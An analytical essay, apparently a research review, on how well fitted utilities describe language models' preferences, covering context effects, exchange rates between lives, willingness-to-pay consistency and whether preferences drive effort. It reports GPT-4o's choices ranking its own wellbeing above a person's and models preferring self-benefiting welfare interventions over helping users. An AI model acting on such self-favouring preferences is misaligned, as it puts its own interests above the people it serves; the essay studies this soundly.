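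For four of these prompts, the correlations were between 0.73 and 0.89. One was a casual rewording that didn't ask the model to do the task, and another explained that other agents would complete whatever the model left. The other two asked which task seemed most enjoyable and which seemed most engaging. When the prompt asked which task was most helpful, the correlation fell to 0.48.

The low figure is a useful control because it shows that the method can detect a real change in the question. It also suggests that the model's usual choices are more than a guess about which task would help most. The higher figures are partly due to the variety of the list, which includes harmful requests that the model ranks near the bottom.

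In the second experiment, each model chose between a change it had suggested for its own benefit, which Anthropic calls a welfare intervention, and being slightly helpful, for example by saving a user several hours. The table gives the share of choices in which each model preferred the intervention.

| Model | Plain question | Question from "the Anthropic model welfare team" | Question with a note about training |
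|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

The note said that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. For Mythos Preview, one passage of the card swaps the last two figures. The order here matches the card's main result and the pattern in the other two models.

Opus 4.6 chose the intervention slightly less than half the time when the question didn't name the asker, and four times in five when it did. The models were fairly consistent, though, when only the wording and the order of the options varied. Anthropic asked each question 30 times in different versions, and Mythos Preview departed from its majority answer in 8% of cases. As in the country experiment, small changes of wording had much less effect than a change in the situation. The three models stayed in the same order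 under every version of the question, so comparisons between models may be more stable than the rates.

### A different preference or a different question?

These shifts may mean that context changes what the model prefers, so that it has one ranking when it writes for Reddit and another when it writes for school. Or the model may keep the same ranking of states of the world, while the context changes what the options mean or what a good answer requires.

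The prompt about leftover tasks shows that wording can change what an option means. If nobody else will do the task that the model rejects, choosing a poem leaves a sick dog's owner without help, but if other agents will handle the rest, the owner still gets help. A chooser with fixed values could reasonably pick differently in the two cases.

Some of the results from the writing tasks may have a similar explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked debts higher when it was writing a Reddit post. Owing a huge sum might make a better story, and it seems unlikely that writing for Reddit makes the model value debt. In a vlog script, "you receive $1 million" could refer to the person on camera instead of the model.

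Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a change in preferences from a change in what the model thinks the user expects. They argue that their conclusion holds either way. That is right for safety testing, where the practical question is whether results from one setting carry over to another. But the difference matters for the claim that a model has a value system, since even a person with fixed values will give different answers to different questions.

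If any change of context can count as changing what the options mean, no set of choices could contradict a fixed ranking. Anyone who defends a fixed ranking this way should therefore say how the meaning of the options changed and predict which choices will shift.

At least some of the effect of context must come from how models reason or interpret the question, because context also shifted their answers to factual questions in the country experiment. Writing for a different audience doesn't change which country has the higher life expectancy, so a shift there can't reflect a change in values. On the two objective traits, 31% of the tests were significant, compared with 40% for matters of taste. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share was higher on the objective traits (14 of 20 tests) than on matters of taste (19 of 40). The shifts on factual questions were small, however, so differences in reasoning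 or interpretation may not explain the larger shifts on matters of taste.

Researchers could learn more by stating in every context who receives the money, what happens to the rejected option, and that the choice concerns the real state of the world rather than the quality of the text. If the rankings then agreed, the original differences would have come from how the model interpreted the options. A change in preference would be more plausible if the rankings still differed.

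An experiment could also separate the writing from the choice. The model would write its Reddit post about the two outcomes and then say privately which one it prefers, knowing that the answer will not appear in the post. If its private ranking matched the one from the neutral prompt, that would suggest the model had answered differently to suit the post. If the Reddit ranking persisted, the context would seem to have changed the model's preference, although the model might also be trying to stay consistent with what it had just written.

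For the welfare interventions, researchers could keep the same asker and vary what happens to the answer. One version of the prompt would say that the welfare team will act on the answer, and another that nobody will read it. If the rate fell in the second version, the model was probably responding to what its answer might achieve. If it stayed high, the mention of the team might itself be a cue to what the model should say. The researchers could check this by having the team ask about choices in which it has no obvious interest. The note about training is harder to classify, because it gives the model a reason to distrust its first answer, and a person with stable values might also change her mind after hearing it.

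Researchers could also test this by training a linear probe to predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations under the neutral prompt, then applying it to the same outcome inside a Reddit or vlog prompt. If the probe's values stayed the same while the choices changed, the context would seem to act after the model has evaluated the outcome. If the values changed with the choices, the context would have affected the evaluation, but this might be because the model interpreted the same words differently.

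## Do the fitted numbers measure how much more one outcome is worth?

A Thurstonian fit might put the kayak at 1.2 and the parrot at 0.2. The gap of 1 describes how reliably the model picks the kayak, not how much more it values the kayak, because the fit contains only choices. The gap's natural unit is the square root in the Thurstonian formula, which combines the noise of both outcomes. A gap of one such unit means that the model picks the kayak in 84% of trials.

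A model can reliably choose one outcome over another even when the difference between them is small. It may pick $10,001 over $10,000 every time because 10,001 is the larger number, and it may also pick $1 million over $10,000 every time. Judging by these choices alone, an extra dollar is as large an improvement as an extra $990,000.

The unit is arbitrary too. In Buchanan and Foster's kind of model, the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference in utility divided by the sampling temperature. Suppose a model picks the kayak 73% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it would pick the kayak 88% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry fit would double every gap. It would be strange to conclude that the model's preference for the kayak is now twice as strong. Mazeika and colleagues found that temperature barely affects the utilities, but their check used a correlation,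 which could not have detected the doubling because it stays the same when every value doubles.

Doubling every gap preserves the ratios between gaps, but those ratios depend on the assumed shape of the noise. So we can say that one gap is three times as large as another only if we assume a particular shape. If one pair has a choice probability of 0.9 and another has 0.999, the second gap is 2.4 times the first with normally distributed noise and 3.1 times with the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. The two curves nearly agree for less decisive choices. For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the ratio is 3.3 with normal noise and 3.4 with the logistic curve.

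### When every choice is unanimous

Suppose a model ranks four gifts in the order kayak, parrot, bicycle, umbrella, and chooses the higher-ranked gift all twenty times for every pair. Placing neighbouring gifts four noise units apart predicts these choices almost perfectly. Moving the kayak and the parrot up together until the parrot is forty units above the bicycle fits about equally well, with a log-likelihood that differs by less than 0.001. The choices therefore determine the order of the gifts but provide almost no information about the distances between them.

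A unanimous edge sets a lower limit on the gap between the two means, but no upper limit. A model that picks the kayak with a probability of 0.86 will pick it twenty times out of twenty about 5% of the time, so after a unanimous result the true probability is probably at least 0.86. That would put the means at least 1.1 noise units apart.

Information about distance therefore comes from pairs on which the model's choice varies. If a chain of such pairs connects the best outcome to the worst, the small gaps along the chain add up to an estimate of the large one. The procedure of Mazeika and colleagues helps because it looks for outcomes with similar utilities. But there may be no complete chain. For example, a model's choices might vary between gifts, and between different numbers of lives saved, while it always chooses saving a life over receiving a gift. The fit could then measure distances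 among gifts and among numbers of lives saved, but not how much more saving a life is worth than a gift.

This problem gets worse as models become more decisive. If a model always chose the higher-ranked outcome, its choices would reveal the ranking but not the distances between outcomes. So greater coherence in larger models does not by itself make the fitted numbers better measures of how much more one outcome is worth. Mazeika and colleagues note that preferences alone determine only the order of the utilities.

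### What lotteries add

Lotteries offer a way to measure distances without relying on noise. Mazeika and colleagues gave models lotteries such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" and fitted a utility to each one from the models' choices. They then compared each lottery's fitted utility with its expected utility, calculated from the fitted utilities of the prizes.

Suppose receiving $100 has a fitted utility of 1 and receiving nothing has a fitted utility of −1. A lottery with an even chance of each then has an expected utility of 0. A ranking requires only that the lottery's fitted utility fall between those of its two prizes, but the expected utility property requires it to be 0. If the utility fitted to the model's choices is −0.3, the absolute error is 0.3. The researchers averaged these errors for each model and found that the average fell as MMLU scores rose.

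They also tested what they call implicit lotteries, in which the model has to work out the probabilities. For example, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 with an average over individual candidates. More capable models again tended to have smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.68 between capability and error.

These results test more than the order of the outcomes. Suppose three outcomes have fitted utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the model values an even lottery between the best and the worst as much as the middle one. Cubing the utilities gives 0, 1 and 8, which keeps the order but raises the lottery's expected utility to 4, while the middle outcome stays at 1. A lottery test can therefore reject a distorted scale that predicts every choice between guaranteed outcomes. When the error is small, the distances that the fit derived from noise in the model's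 choices agree with those implied by how it values lotteries, which the fitting procedure doesn't guarantee.

The average error is a poor guide to how close the agreement is. If a model placed each even lottery at a random point between its prizes, the average error would be a quarter of the gap between the prizes. Lotteries over similar prizes will therefore produce small errors whatever the model does, so the error as a share of the gap would be more informative. Weaker models also have noisier fitted utilities, which would produce part of the trend even if every model treated chance in the same way. Because absolute errors have no direction, they can't distinguish random mistakes from a consistent dislike of risk, which would put every lottery slightly too low.

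The implicit lotteries are also a weak test if a model's utilities for all the Democratic candidates are about equal, because any average of them will then be close to its utility for "a Democrat wins", whichever probabilities the researchers use. The test is hard to pass only when the candidates' utilities differ widely. Researchers then also need the model's own forecast of the nominee, because an error could otherwise mean that this forecast differs from the probabilities they used.

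A low average error also doesn't show that a model satisfies each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models on these conditions, explains that one of them, continuity, rules out lexicographic preferences. Someone has such preferences if she would refuse to risk a life for any sum of money, however small the risk. Her choices therefore set no exchange rate between money and lives.

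Independence is more controversial. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), a computer-checked proof of the theorem, mentions the Allais paradox as the most famous evidence that people violate it. In the usual version, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies

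0.11 × U($1 million) > 0.10 × U($5 million),

and the second implies the opposite. Models learn from text by people who choose this way, so a stricter lottery test would include such pairs.

### From utilities to exchange rates

The most widely quoted numbers in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates. To calculate them, Mazeika and colleagues write outcomes that combine a good, such as lives saved in a particular country, with different quantities N. They fit a utility to each outcome and then draw a curve through the utilities for each good:

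U(N) = a ln N + b.

Since ln 1 = 0, b is the utility of a single unit. The slope a describes how quickly utility rises with quantity, and each doubling adds the same amount, a ln 2.

To find the rate between two goods X and Y, we set their utilities equal. If both curves have the same slope, then

a ln N(X) + b(X) = a ln N(Y) + b(Y), and so N(X)/N(Y) = e^((b(Y) − b(X))/a).

Suppose that a = 0.5 and that one life in country Y has a utility 1.15 higher than one life in country X. The exponent is 1.15/0.5 = 2.3, and e^2.3 is about 10, so about ten lives in X have the same utility as one in Y.

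Because the gap is in the exponent, a small error in the gap causes a large error in the rate. An error of 0.45 in the gap changes the exponent by 0.9 and multiplies or divides the rate by about 2.5, so the true rate could be anywhere from 4 to 25. That factor is about as large as the 2.47-fold shift that Trhlik and colleagues found across contexts, though they calculate their rates differently.

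The slope matters just as much as the gap:

| Slope a | Utility added by doubling the number of lives | Exchange rate for a gap of 1.15 | Effect of an error of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 3 to 1 | factor of 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 10 to 1 | factor of 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 99 to 1 | factor of 6 |

An extreme exchange rate can therefore arise because the country strongly affects the model's choices or because the number has little effect on them. The gap between the countries is the same in all three rows. A person who gives nearly the same answer whether a charity saves 2,000 birds or 20,000 would also have extreme exchange rates between species, even if she only mildly preferred one species to another.

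Mazeika and colleagues report that the logarithmic curves often fit very well, and they exclude any good whose curve has a mean squared error above 0.05. A curve at that limit is typically off by about 0.22 at each point, which at a slope of 0.5 corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in the rate. Averaging over several quantities should reduce the error in b, unless the curve's errors are systematic.

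If the slopes differ, the exchange rate between lives in two countries depends on how many lives are compared, which a chart with one number per country can't show. Suppose the slope is 0.5 for X and 0.6 for Y, and a single life in Y still scores 1.15 higher than one in X. One life in Y then matches ten in X, but a hundred lives in Y match about 2,500 in X, or 25 for each.

Refusals also affect the exchange rates. In their replication, Zhou and Ackerman count each answer they can't interpret as half a vote for each option. If a model refuses to compare lives in different countries but compares different numbers of lives within one country, this rule narrows the gaps between countries and moves the rates towards 1. Leaving the refusals out would give more extreme rates for the same model.

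An exchange rate doesn't strictly require cardinal utilities, because it is the ratio at which the model is indifferent between two outcomes. If a model picks one life in Japan over eight in the United States, but twelve in the United States over one in Japan, the rate lies between 8 and 12 on any scale that preserves the ranking. Only the fitted curve needs cardinal assumptions, because it fills in the quantities between those on the list and smooths out errors. Data on how often the model picks each option at quantities just above and below the claimed rate would therefore be more convincing than the curve.

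On a logarithmic curve, the average of U(1) and U(100) is U(10). If the curve measured worth, a model that values lotteries at their expected utility would be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and an even chance of saving one or a hundred, even though the gamble saves about fifty on average. Testing this would show whether the curve measures how much the model values additional lives or only how reliably it tells larger numbers from smaller ones.

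### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika and colleagues used this method to calculate an exchange rate for GPT-4o of about ten American lives to one Japanese life. Lives in the United States ranked well below lives in China, which ranked below lives in Pakistan. In a similar experiment on religion, the rate was about ten Christian lives to one atheist life. A third experiment compared quality-adjusted life years (a year in full health counts as one) for particular people and AIs. GPT-4o's choices ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people.

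The researchers call these biases morally concerning. They say GPT-4o might deny such preferences if asked directly, and that the rates can be seen only by analysing many choices together.

Critics accept that GPT-4o gave these answers but dispute what the answers mean. Asking which state of the world the model would prefer could amount to asking it to choose between two pieces of news, rather than to decide whom to save. If we hear that an American has recovered from malaria, we also learn that an American caught malaria, which is more surprising and worrying than a Nigerian catching it. Someone who values both lives equally might therefore prefer the news from Nigeria. This effect is probably weaker for terminal illness, the example used in the experiment, because terminal illness occurs everywhere.

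One critic reran the experiment on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with each option stating which group would survive and which would die. The preferences between countries and religions became much weaker, though the exchange rates still weren't exactly 1 to 1. The rates also reportedly move much closer to 1 to 1 when models reason before they answer. A defender can reply that the more explicit wording describes a different state of the world, so the utilities should change. But anyone who hears that a model would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life will imagine the explicit version.

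### Letting the model answer "No preference"

Alternatively, GPT-4o may have no preference between the countries, and the forced choice may produce the ranking. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested this by asking GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one of the same countries and saving a person from another. One version of the question used a five-point scale from "Strongly prefer Option A" to "Strongly prefer Option B", with "No preference" in the middle. The other left out the middle point. They compared all 55 pairs of the eleven countries in both orders, three times each, at a temperature of 1.

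With the five-point scale, GPT-4o answered "No preference" in every comparison, so all eleven countries received the same score. With the four-point scale, some countries scored consistently higher than others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. The researchers averaged over both orders of each pair, so a fixed position bias can't explain these differences. GPT-4o seems somewhat inclined to favour certain countries when it must favour one.

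A chooser can consistently favor people in one country without valuing them much more. Suppose someone always saves the larger group and breaks ties in favor of Japan over the United States. She always saves one person in Japan over one American, but she saves two Americans over one person in Japan. Her exchange rate is close to 1 to 1, yet her choices between single lives are as lopsided as those of someone who would sacrifice a hundred Americans for one person in Japan.

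Khan and colleagues always compared one life with one life, so their experiment doesn't measure exchange rates. They partly acknowledge this when they point out that they score the answers differently. Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives, and a pure tie-breaking rule would not have given them a rate of 10 to 1. So the neutral answers cast doubt on the claim that GPT-4o values lives unequally, but they don't explain the 10 to 1 rate.

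The best defence of the original result is that GPT-4o may have learned in training to answer "No preference" even when it has one. Developers train assistants to treat people equally, but that training can change a model's stated views without changing its other choices. Similarly, people who deny any prejudice in a survey may still favour one group when they hire. A forced choice would then reveal a preference that the neutral option conceals.

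This defence is plausible, but training also shaped the forced answers, and limiting the model to a single letter doesn't by itself make its answer a better guide to what it prefers. The defence also needs evidence that the forced ranking predicts something else, such as how GPT-4o would distribute medical supplies between countries. Without such evidence, we can't tell a hidden preference from a meaningless tie-break. And if the model treats lives equally whenever it has the option, equal treatment may be the value that matters in practice.

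Varying the number of people on each side while keeping the neutral option would help separate these explanations. Suppose GPT-4o compares five people in the United States with one in Japan. If it values lives equally, it should choose the five. If the rate is 10 to 1 and its answers reflect that rate, it should choose the one. If it answers "No preference" even with a hundred people against one, the answer can't mean that it values the lives equally, and more likely reflects a rule against comparing nationalities.

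### Asking for amounts in dollars

A more direct way to measure how much an outcome is worth is to ask the model for a dollar amount. The answers are then in dollars instead of units of the model's noise, and answers to different questions can be checked against each other. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) did this with six models for flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

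Each prompt included a short description of a user, such as "Keeping the fare low is my main priority", and the model judged what that user would pay rather than reporting its own preferences. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about any utilities of the models themselves, but it tests whether models can produce amounts that agree with one another. Assistants that shop or book for people need to judge what a user would pay, and several existing systems fit utility functions to such judgments.

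There were two kinds of question. An item question asked for the most the user would pay for something, such as a particular flight. An offer question gave two flights with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. A positive answer meant a price increase.

Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay at most $400 for flight X and $500 for flight Y, and the airlines charge $300 and $350. The user would gain $100 from buying X and $150 from buying Y, so the price of Y could rise by $50 before she became indifferent. If the model's answer to the offer question is $20, the two methods differ by $30. This calculation assumes that the value of an offer is the value of the item minus its price, which economists call quasi-linear utility.

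Ford and colleagues ran one global test and two local ones:

- **Global test.** They gave each item its own dollar value, chose the values that best matched all the answers, and measured the error that remained.
- **Path test.** They compared the answer for two offers with the sum of the answers along a path through a third offer. If moving from X to Z is worth $20 and from Z to Y $30, then moving from X to Y should be worth $50.
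- **Price test.** They compared the answer to an offer question with the difference between two item questions, as in the example above.

They used three user descriptions for each kind of purchase, giving nine groups of questions per model, and asked every question fifteen times. All the tests compare average answers, so random variation between calls should not count as inconsistency. For the global test, they estimated how much error this variation alone would produce and corrected for testing nine groups. Five models failed this test in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed it in four.

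The first three numeric columns show the remaining error in the global test, and the next two show how often the local tests found a statistically significant disagreement. The last column counts price tests in which the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers.

| Model | Flights | Apartments, per month | Hotels, per night | Path test | Price test | Reversals in 48 price tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
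| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 | $38 | $109 | 69% | 85% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 | $48 | $104 | 53% | 77% | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 | $52 | $106 | 39% | 83% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 | $74 | $128 | 40% | 65% | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 | $142 | $198 | 55% | 88% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 | $65 | $247 | 6% | 42% | 1 |

For flights and apartments, the errors are between 1.6% and 6.1% of the average price. An assistant could probably tolerate errors of that size when the offers are far apart in value. For hotels, the errors are between 19% and 45%, large enough to make the amounts nearly useless.

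However, the hotel test was unusual in having only three kinds of room, rated from half a star to five stars, each offered at $100, $550 and $1,000. Three dollar values had to account for the answers to 23 questions, whereas the flight test had 19 values for 38 questions. Quasi-linear utility is also least plausible at such prices. A traveller on a tight budget may mind a rise from $550 to $1,000 much more than one from $100 to $550, so her answers could fail the test even if her preferences were complete and transitive.

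Qwen's low failure rates don't mean that it is more consistent. Its error for apartments is larger than GPT-5.5's but isn't statistically significant in any of the three groups, while GPT-5.5's is significant in all three. Qwen's answers must vary more between calls, which makes real inconsistencies harder to detect and accounts for some of its measured error.

In an additional experiment with the path test, Ford and colleagues changed only an apartment's size or a flight's travel time, and split the change into two to sixteen steps. For all six models, the average error was larger with eight or sixteen steps than with two. GPT-OSS 120B's rose from 8% of the price to 36%, and GPT-5.5's from 6% to 12%. Rounding might be one cause. If each tiny improvement is priced at $10 or more, sixteen of them could add up to more than the whole change is worth. The experiment covered only four paths, so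 the exact figures may not apply to other purchases.

Vague descriptions such as "price still matters" don't specify how much it matters, but that vagueness alone would not produce these failures. The equations involve only sums and differences, so they also hold for averages over many hypothetical users. A model's choices could reflect a different user on every call and still pass, as long as the mix of users was the same for the item questions and the offer questions. The frequent failures of the price test suggest that the form of the question changes the amounts.

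The order of the offers was much more stable than the amounts. In the price test, the two methods disagreed significantly in 42% to 88% of comparisons, but they clearly favoured opposite offers in at most 6 of 48. A fitted ranking may therefore be a reasonable guide to which offer a model will recommend, even if the dollar values behind it are unreliable. People's stated willingness to pay also depends on how they are asked. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so we don't know whether the models are less consistent than the users they stand in for.

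## Do the utilities predict what the model does?

Fitted utilities matter for safety mainly if they predict more than the kind of answer they came from. Three claims of increasing strength are easily confused:

- The utilities predict the model's other forced choices.
- They predict its answers when it can write freely.
- They move it to act, so that it works harder for an outcome it ranks high than for one it ranks low.

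Held-out accuracy supports the claim about forced choices, at least for pairs with a clear winner. Mazeika and colleagues also use forced choices to look for signs of goals. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states, and set the probability that each start would lead to each end. One starting state might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20%. If a model values the starting states only as means to an end, their utilities should follow from those probabilities and the value of the endings. The utilities fit this prediction better in more capable models, but the fit disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. They suggest this may be a sign of goal-directed planning. The result shows that the utilities reflect how likely one state is to lead to another, but the models only compared states and did not have to plan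 or carry out anything.

### Which painting would you save?

Mazeika and colleagues tested free-text choices with open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire if it could save only one. They compared each answer with the model's utilities for all the possible options. The largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of cases, and this share rose with capability.

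How good this result is depends on the number of options. A model picking at random would name its favourite 50% of the time with two options, 10% with ten and 2% with fifty. A model might also name the most famous painting in both formats simply because texts about the museum mention it most often, so a better baseline would be the share of answers that match the most famous option.

The score also treats all misses alike, even though naming a painting with nearly the highest utility is a much smaller miss than naming the one with the lowest. More capable models may score higher partly because they know the collection better, since a small model that doesn't know it could name a painting that isn't in it.

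The result is still evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the letters A and B or on seeing two options side by side. Mazeika and colleagues go further and suggest that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. But the free-text answer is also a statement about an imaginary situation, with no effect on any real painting. The same habits of speech could produce both the forced choices and the free-text answers without either one guiding the other.

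### Writing for a good cause

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Each of the seven models had four rankings, three of lives saved and one of political policies. From each ranking, they drew pairs with one outcome from the top third and one from the bottom third.

For each pair, the model did the same writing task twice. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's piece won. The two versions of the prompt differed only in whether that outcome was the high-ranked or the low-ranked one. The four tasks were writing essays, abstracts for grant proposals, postmortems (reports on what went wrong in a technical incident) and translations from Chinese to English. There were 75 pairs for each combination of model, list and task, for a total of 8,400 comparisons.

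Three other models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5 mini, then judged which piece was better. They saw the task and both pieces, in both orders, but not the promised outcomes. The majority decided each comparison, and the researchers left out ties. If the writers were more motivated by high-ranked outcomes, the pieces written for those outcomes should have won clearly more than half of the remaining comparisons.

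They won 51.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

A null result like this could also mean that the models can't vary the quality of their writing, or that the judges can't detect the differences. The researchers therefore changed other parts of the prompt. In one comparison, both versions promised to fund healthcare at a children's hospital, but one ended with a plea for maximum effort. In another, the prompt called the model either "world-class" or "skilled" at the task. A third compared a harmful outcome, such as research into bioweapons that target particular ethnic groups, with a competition that had no sponsor. The table shows how often the piece written under the first condition won.

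| Conditions compared | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

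The plea for effort reliably improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and the three exceptions were all translations. It also changed the texts in ways that don't depend on the judges. For example, it made essays about 17 words longer, whereas a high-ranked outcome added 0.3 words. Harmful outcomes made the writing worse, even after the researchers removed refusals.

### How small an effect could the test have missed?

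The count of 0 out of 28 is weaker evidence than it seems. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties, leaving an average of about 138 per combination of model and task. After correcting for testing 28 combinations, a model had to win roughly 64% of those to count as a success. The overall figure is more informative. Even the top of its confidence interval is only 3.6 points above chance, compared with 26.8 points for the plea, so any average effect of the ranking is probably small.

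Another problem is that even the low-ranked outcomes in three of the lists are good. DeepSeek V3.2's lowest-ranked outcome on the religion list is saving one Hindu, and its highest is saving a thousand Christians. A person who cared about lives might do her best in both cases and write equally good essays. Zhou and Ackerman partly address this by comparing ranked outcomes with a competition in which nothing was at stake. In that comparison too, the writing did not improve with the utility of the outcome, even when the prize was saving a thousand lives.

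A larger difference in utility also didn't reliably make the high-ranked side more likely to win. Each additional unit multiplied its odds of winning by an estimated 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. The tenth of pairs with the largest differences had the highest win rate, 57.3%, but that advantage came entirely from the list of policies, where the bottom outcomes include a total ban on abortion and mass deportation. The models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked very low, rather than better for those they ranked high.

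This resembles the effect of the harmful outcomes, which the researchers chose separately and didn't include in the rankings. The models would almost certainly have ranked a bioweapons programme at the bottom, so a utility function that covered it would have predicted the poor writing. But developers also train models to avoid helping with such projects, and a weakened form of refusal would also produce poor writing. Adding the harmful outcomes to the forced choices could help separate these explanations. If quality declined steadily as utility fell, the ranking would help explain it. A sudden drop for outcomes that the models are trained to refuse would suggest that the cause is refusal training instead.

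The researchers also tried tests with correct answers and found no reliable benefit. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, models solved 57.7% with a high-ranked outcome, 59.5% with a low-ranked one and 57.3% with none. These results add little evidence, because a strong plea for effort had not improved programming scores either. The researchers chose the four writing tasks because pleas did make a difference there, which makes those tasks a fairer test of motivation.

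### Why might a preferred outcome have no effect?

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that forced choices don't identify desires that motivate the models. On this view, a model can judge that saving a thousand people is better than saving one without being disposed to do either, much as it can judge that one city is larger than another. This fits the data well, but there are two other explanations under which the models could have a motive that the experiment failed to engage.

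The models may not have believed the offer. A sponsor who will save a thousand people from a terminal illness if an essay wins a competition isn't very plausible, and a model that recognised a test would have no reason to try harder. Harmful outcomes in similar prompts did affect the writing, so the models took in the text about the prize. That doesn't show they believed it, since a model trained to avoid bioweapons may react to the word even in a story.

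Better evidence comes from a version of the essay task in which the models could reason before writing. The result was again null, and in their written reasoning the models rarely expressed suspicion and more often took the offer at face value. However, a model may have doubts that it doesn't write down. Researchers could make the offer more credible by promising modest donations that they intend to make and giving the model a way to check past payments.

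The models may also have learned in training to do every task equally well. The plea for effort rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that the writing is already as good as the models can make it. Pieces written with the plea easily beat pieces from the ordinary prompt, but pieces written for high-ranked outcomes won only 48.6% of their comparisons with pieces from the ordinary prompt, so they clearly had room to improve.

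But developers train assistants to follow instructions, and a plea for effort is an instruction, while the promised outcome is only a fact about the sponsor. The prompts even included instructions to focus solely on the task, such as the essay topic, and not to mention the competition. A conscientious translator would produce the same translation whether or not she cared about the client's charity. If assistants have learned to be impartial in this way, their effort would reveal nothing about their preferences.

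All seven models had been through assistant training, so the experiment can't show whether they lack the motive or training has disconnected it from their effort. Testing models that haven't had this training would help, if they can do the tasks well enough. Another option is to make effort scarce by giving a model a fixed number of words to divide between two essays, one of which would fund an outcome it prefers. Writing both essays equally well would no longer be the obvious way to be a good assistant, although the model might still split the words evenly out of habit. Running the original experiment on people would also help, since we don't know how much better they would write for a thousand lives than for one.

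### Advice and choices in context

Effort is only one way a preference could affect behaviour. A model that ranks people of one nationality above another could favour them when recommending who should get a loan, without writing any better or worse. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The null result for effort therefore makes only one route from ranking to behaviour less likely. Biased rankings could still cause harm through advice, which is probably the more important route for a chatbot.

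One way to study this is to compare a model's general statements with its choices in particular cases. For *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions about topics such as morality, risk and fairness, and several concrete scenarios for each. They took a model's answers to ten paraphrases of each general question as its stated preference for a principle, and its choices in the scenarios as what they call its revealed preference.

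The probability of following a given principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took sides in the scenarios but gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

Some of this difference must be chance. If a model is evenly split, two sets of ten answers will differ by about 18 points on average, and the study has no baseline for chance differences. Gu and colleagues also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which was 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini. They interpret GPT-4.1's higher value as a sign that context affects its internal reasoning more deeply. But they calculate both measures from the same answers, and the divergence gives extra weight to changes that start near 0% or 100%. A rise from 1% to 20% gives a divergence of 0.43, whereas a rise from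 40% to 59% gives only 0.07.

The examples are also less contradictory than the averages suggest. GPT-4.1 said it was morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It would steer a car away from five pedestrians and into one, but not into two. The researchers count its refusal to steer into two as a departure from the principle, but someone can accept one death to save five without accepting two.

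In another case, GPT-4.1 said that people generally prioritise looks over money when choosing a partner. It then chose the more attractive partner when the prompt called it Peter, and the richer one when the prompt called it Kate. The first answer is a belief about people, while the choices may be guesses about what Peter and Kate would do. The model's explanation is more informative, because it justified Kate's choice by compatibility and never mentioned her gender, the relevant difference between the two prompts. A model's account of its reasons may therefore leave out what changed its answer.

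Despite the name, these revealed preferences are also forced choices between A and B. The study is good evidence that a model's answer to a general question is a poor guide to its answers in particular cases, but it doesn't test whether utilities fitted to many particular choices would predict what a model does.

### Costs recovered from medical decisions

In a medical task, the model's answer is much closer to an action, because the job is to recommend a diagnosis. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four models stylised cases of heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each case, they asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition and, in a separate prompt, asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

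They then looked for the costs that would best explain the decisions. Let p be the model's probability that the patient is ill. Each decision has an expected cost:

- diagnosing the illness costs (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm
- ruling it out costs p times the cost of a missed illness
- deferring has a fixed cost

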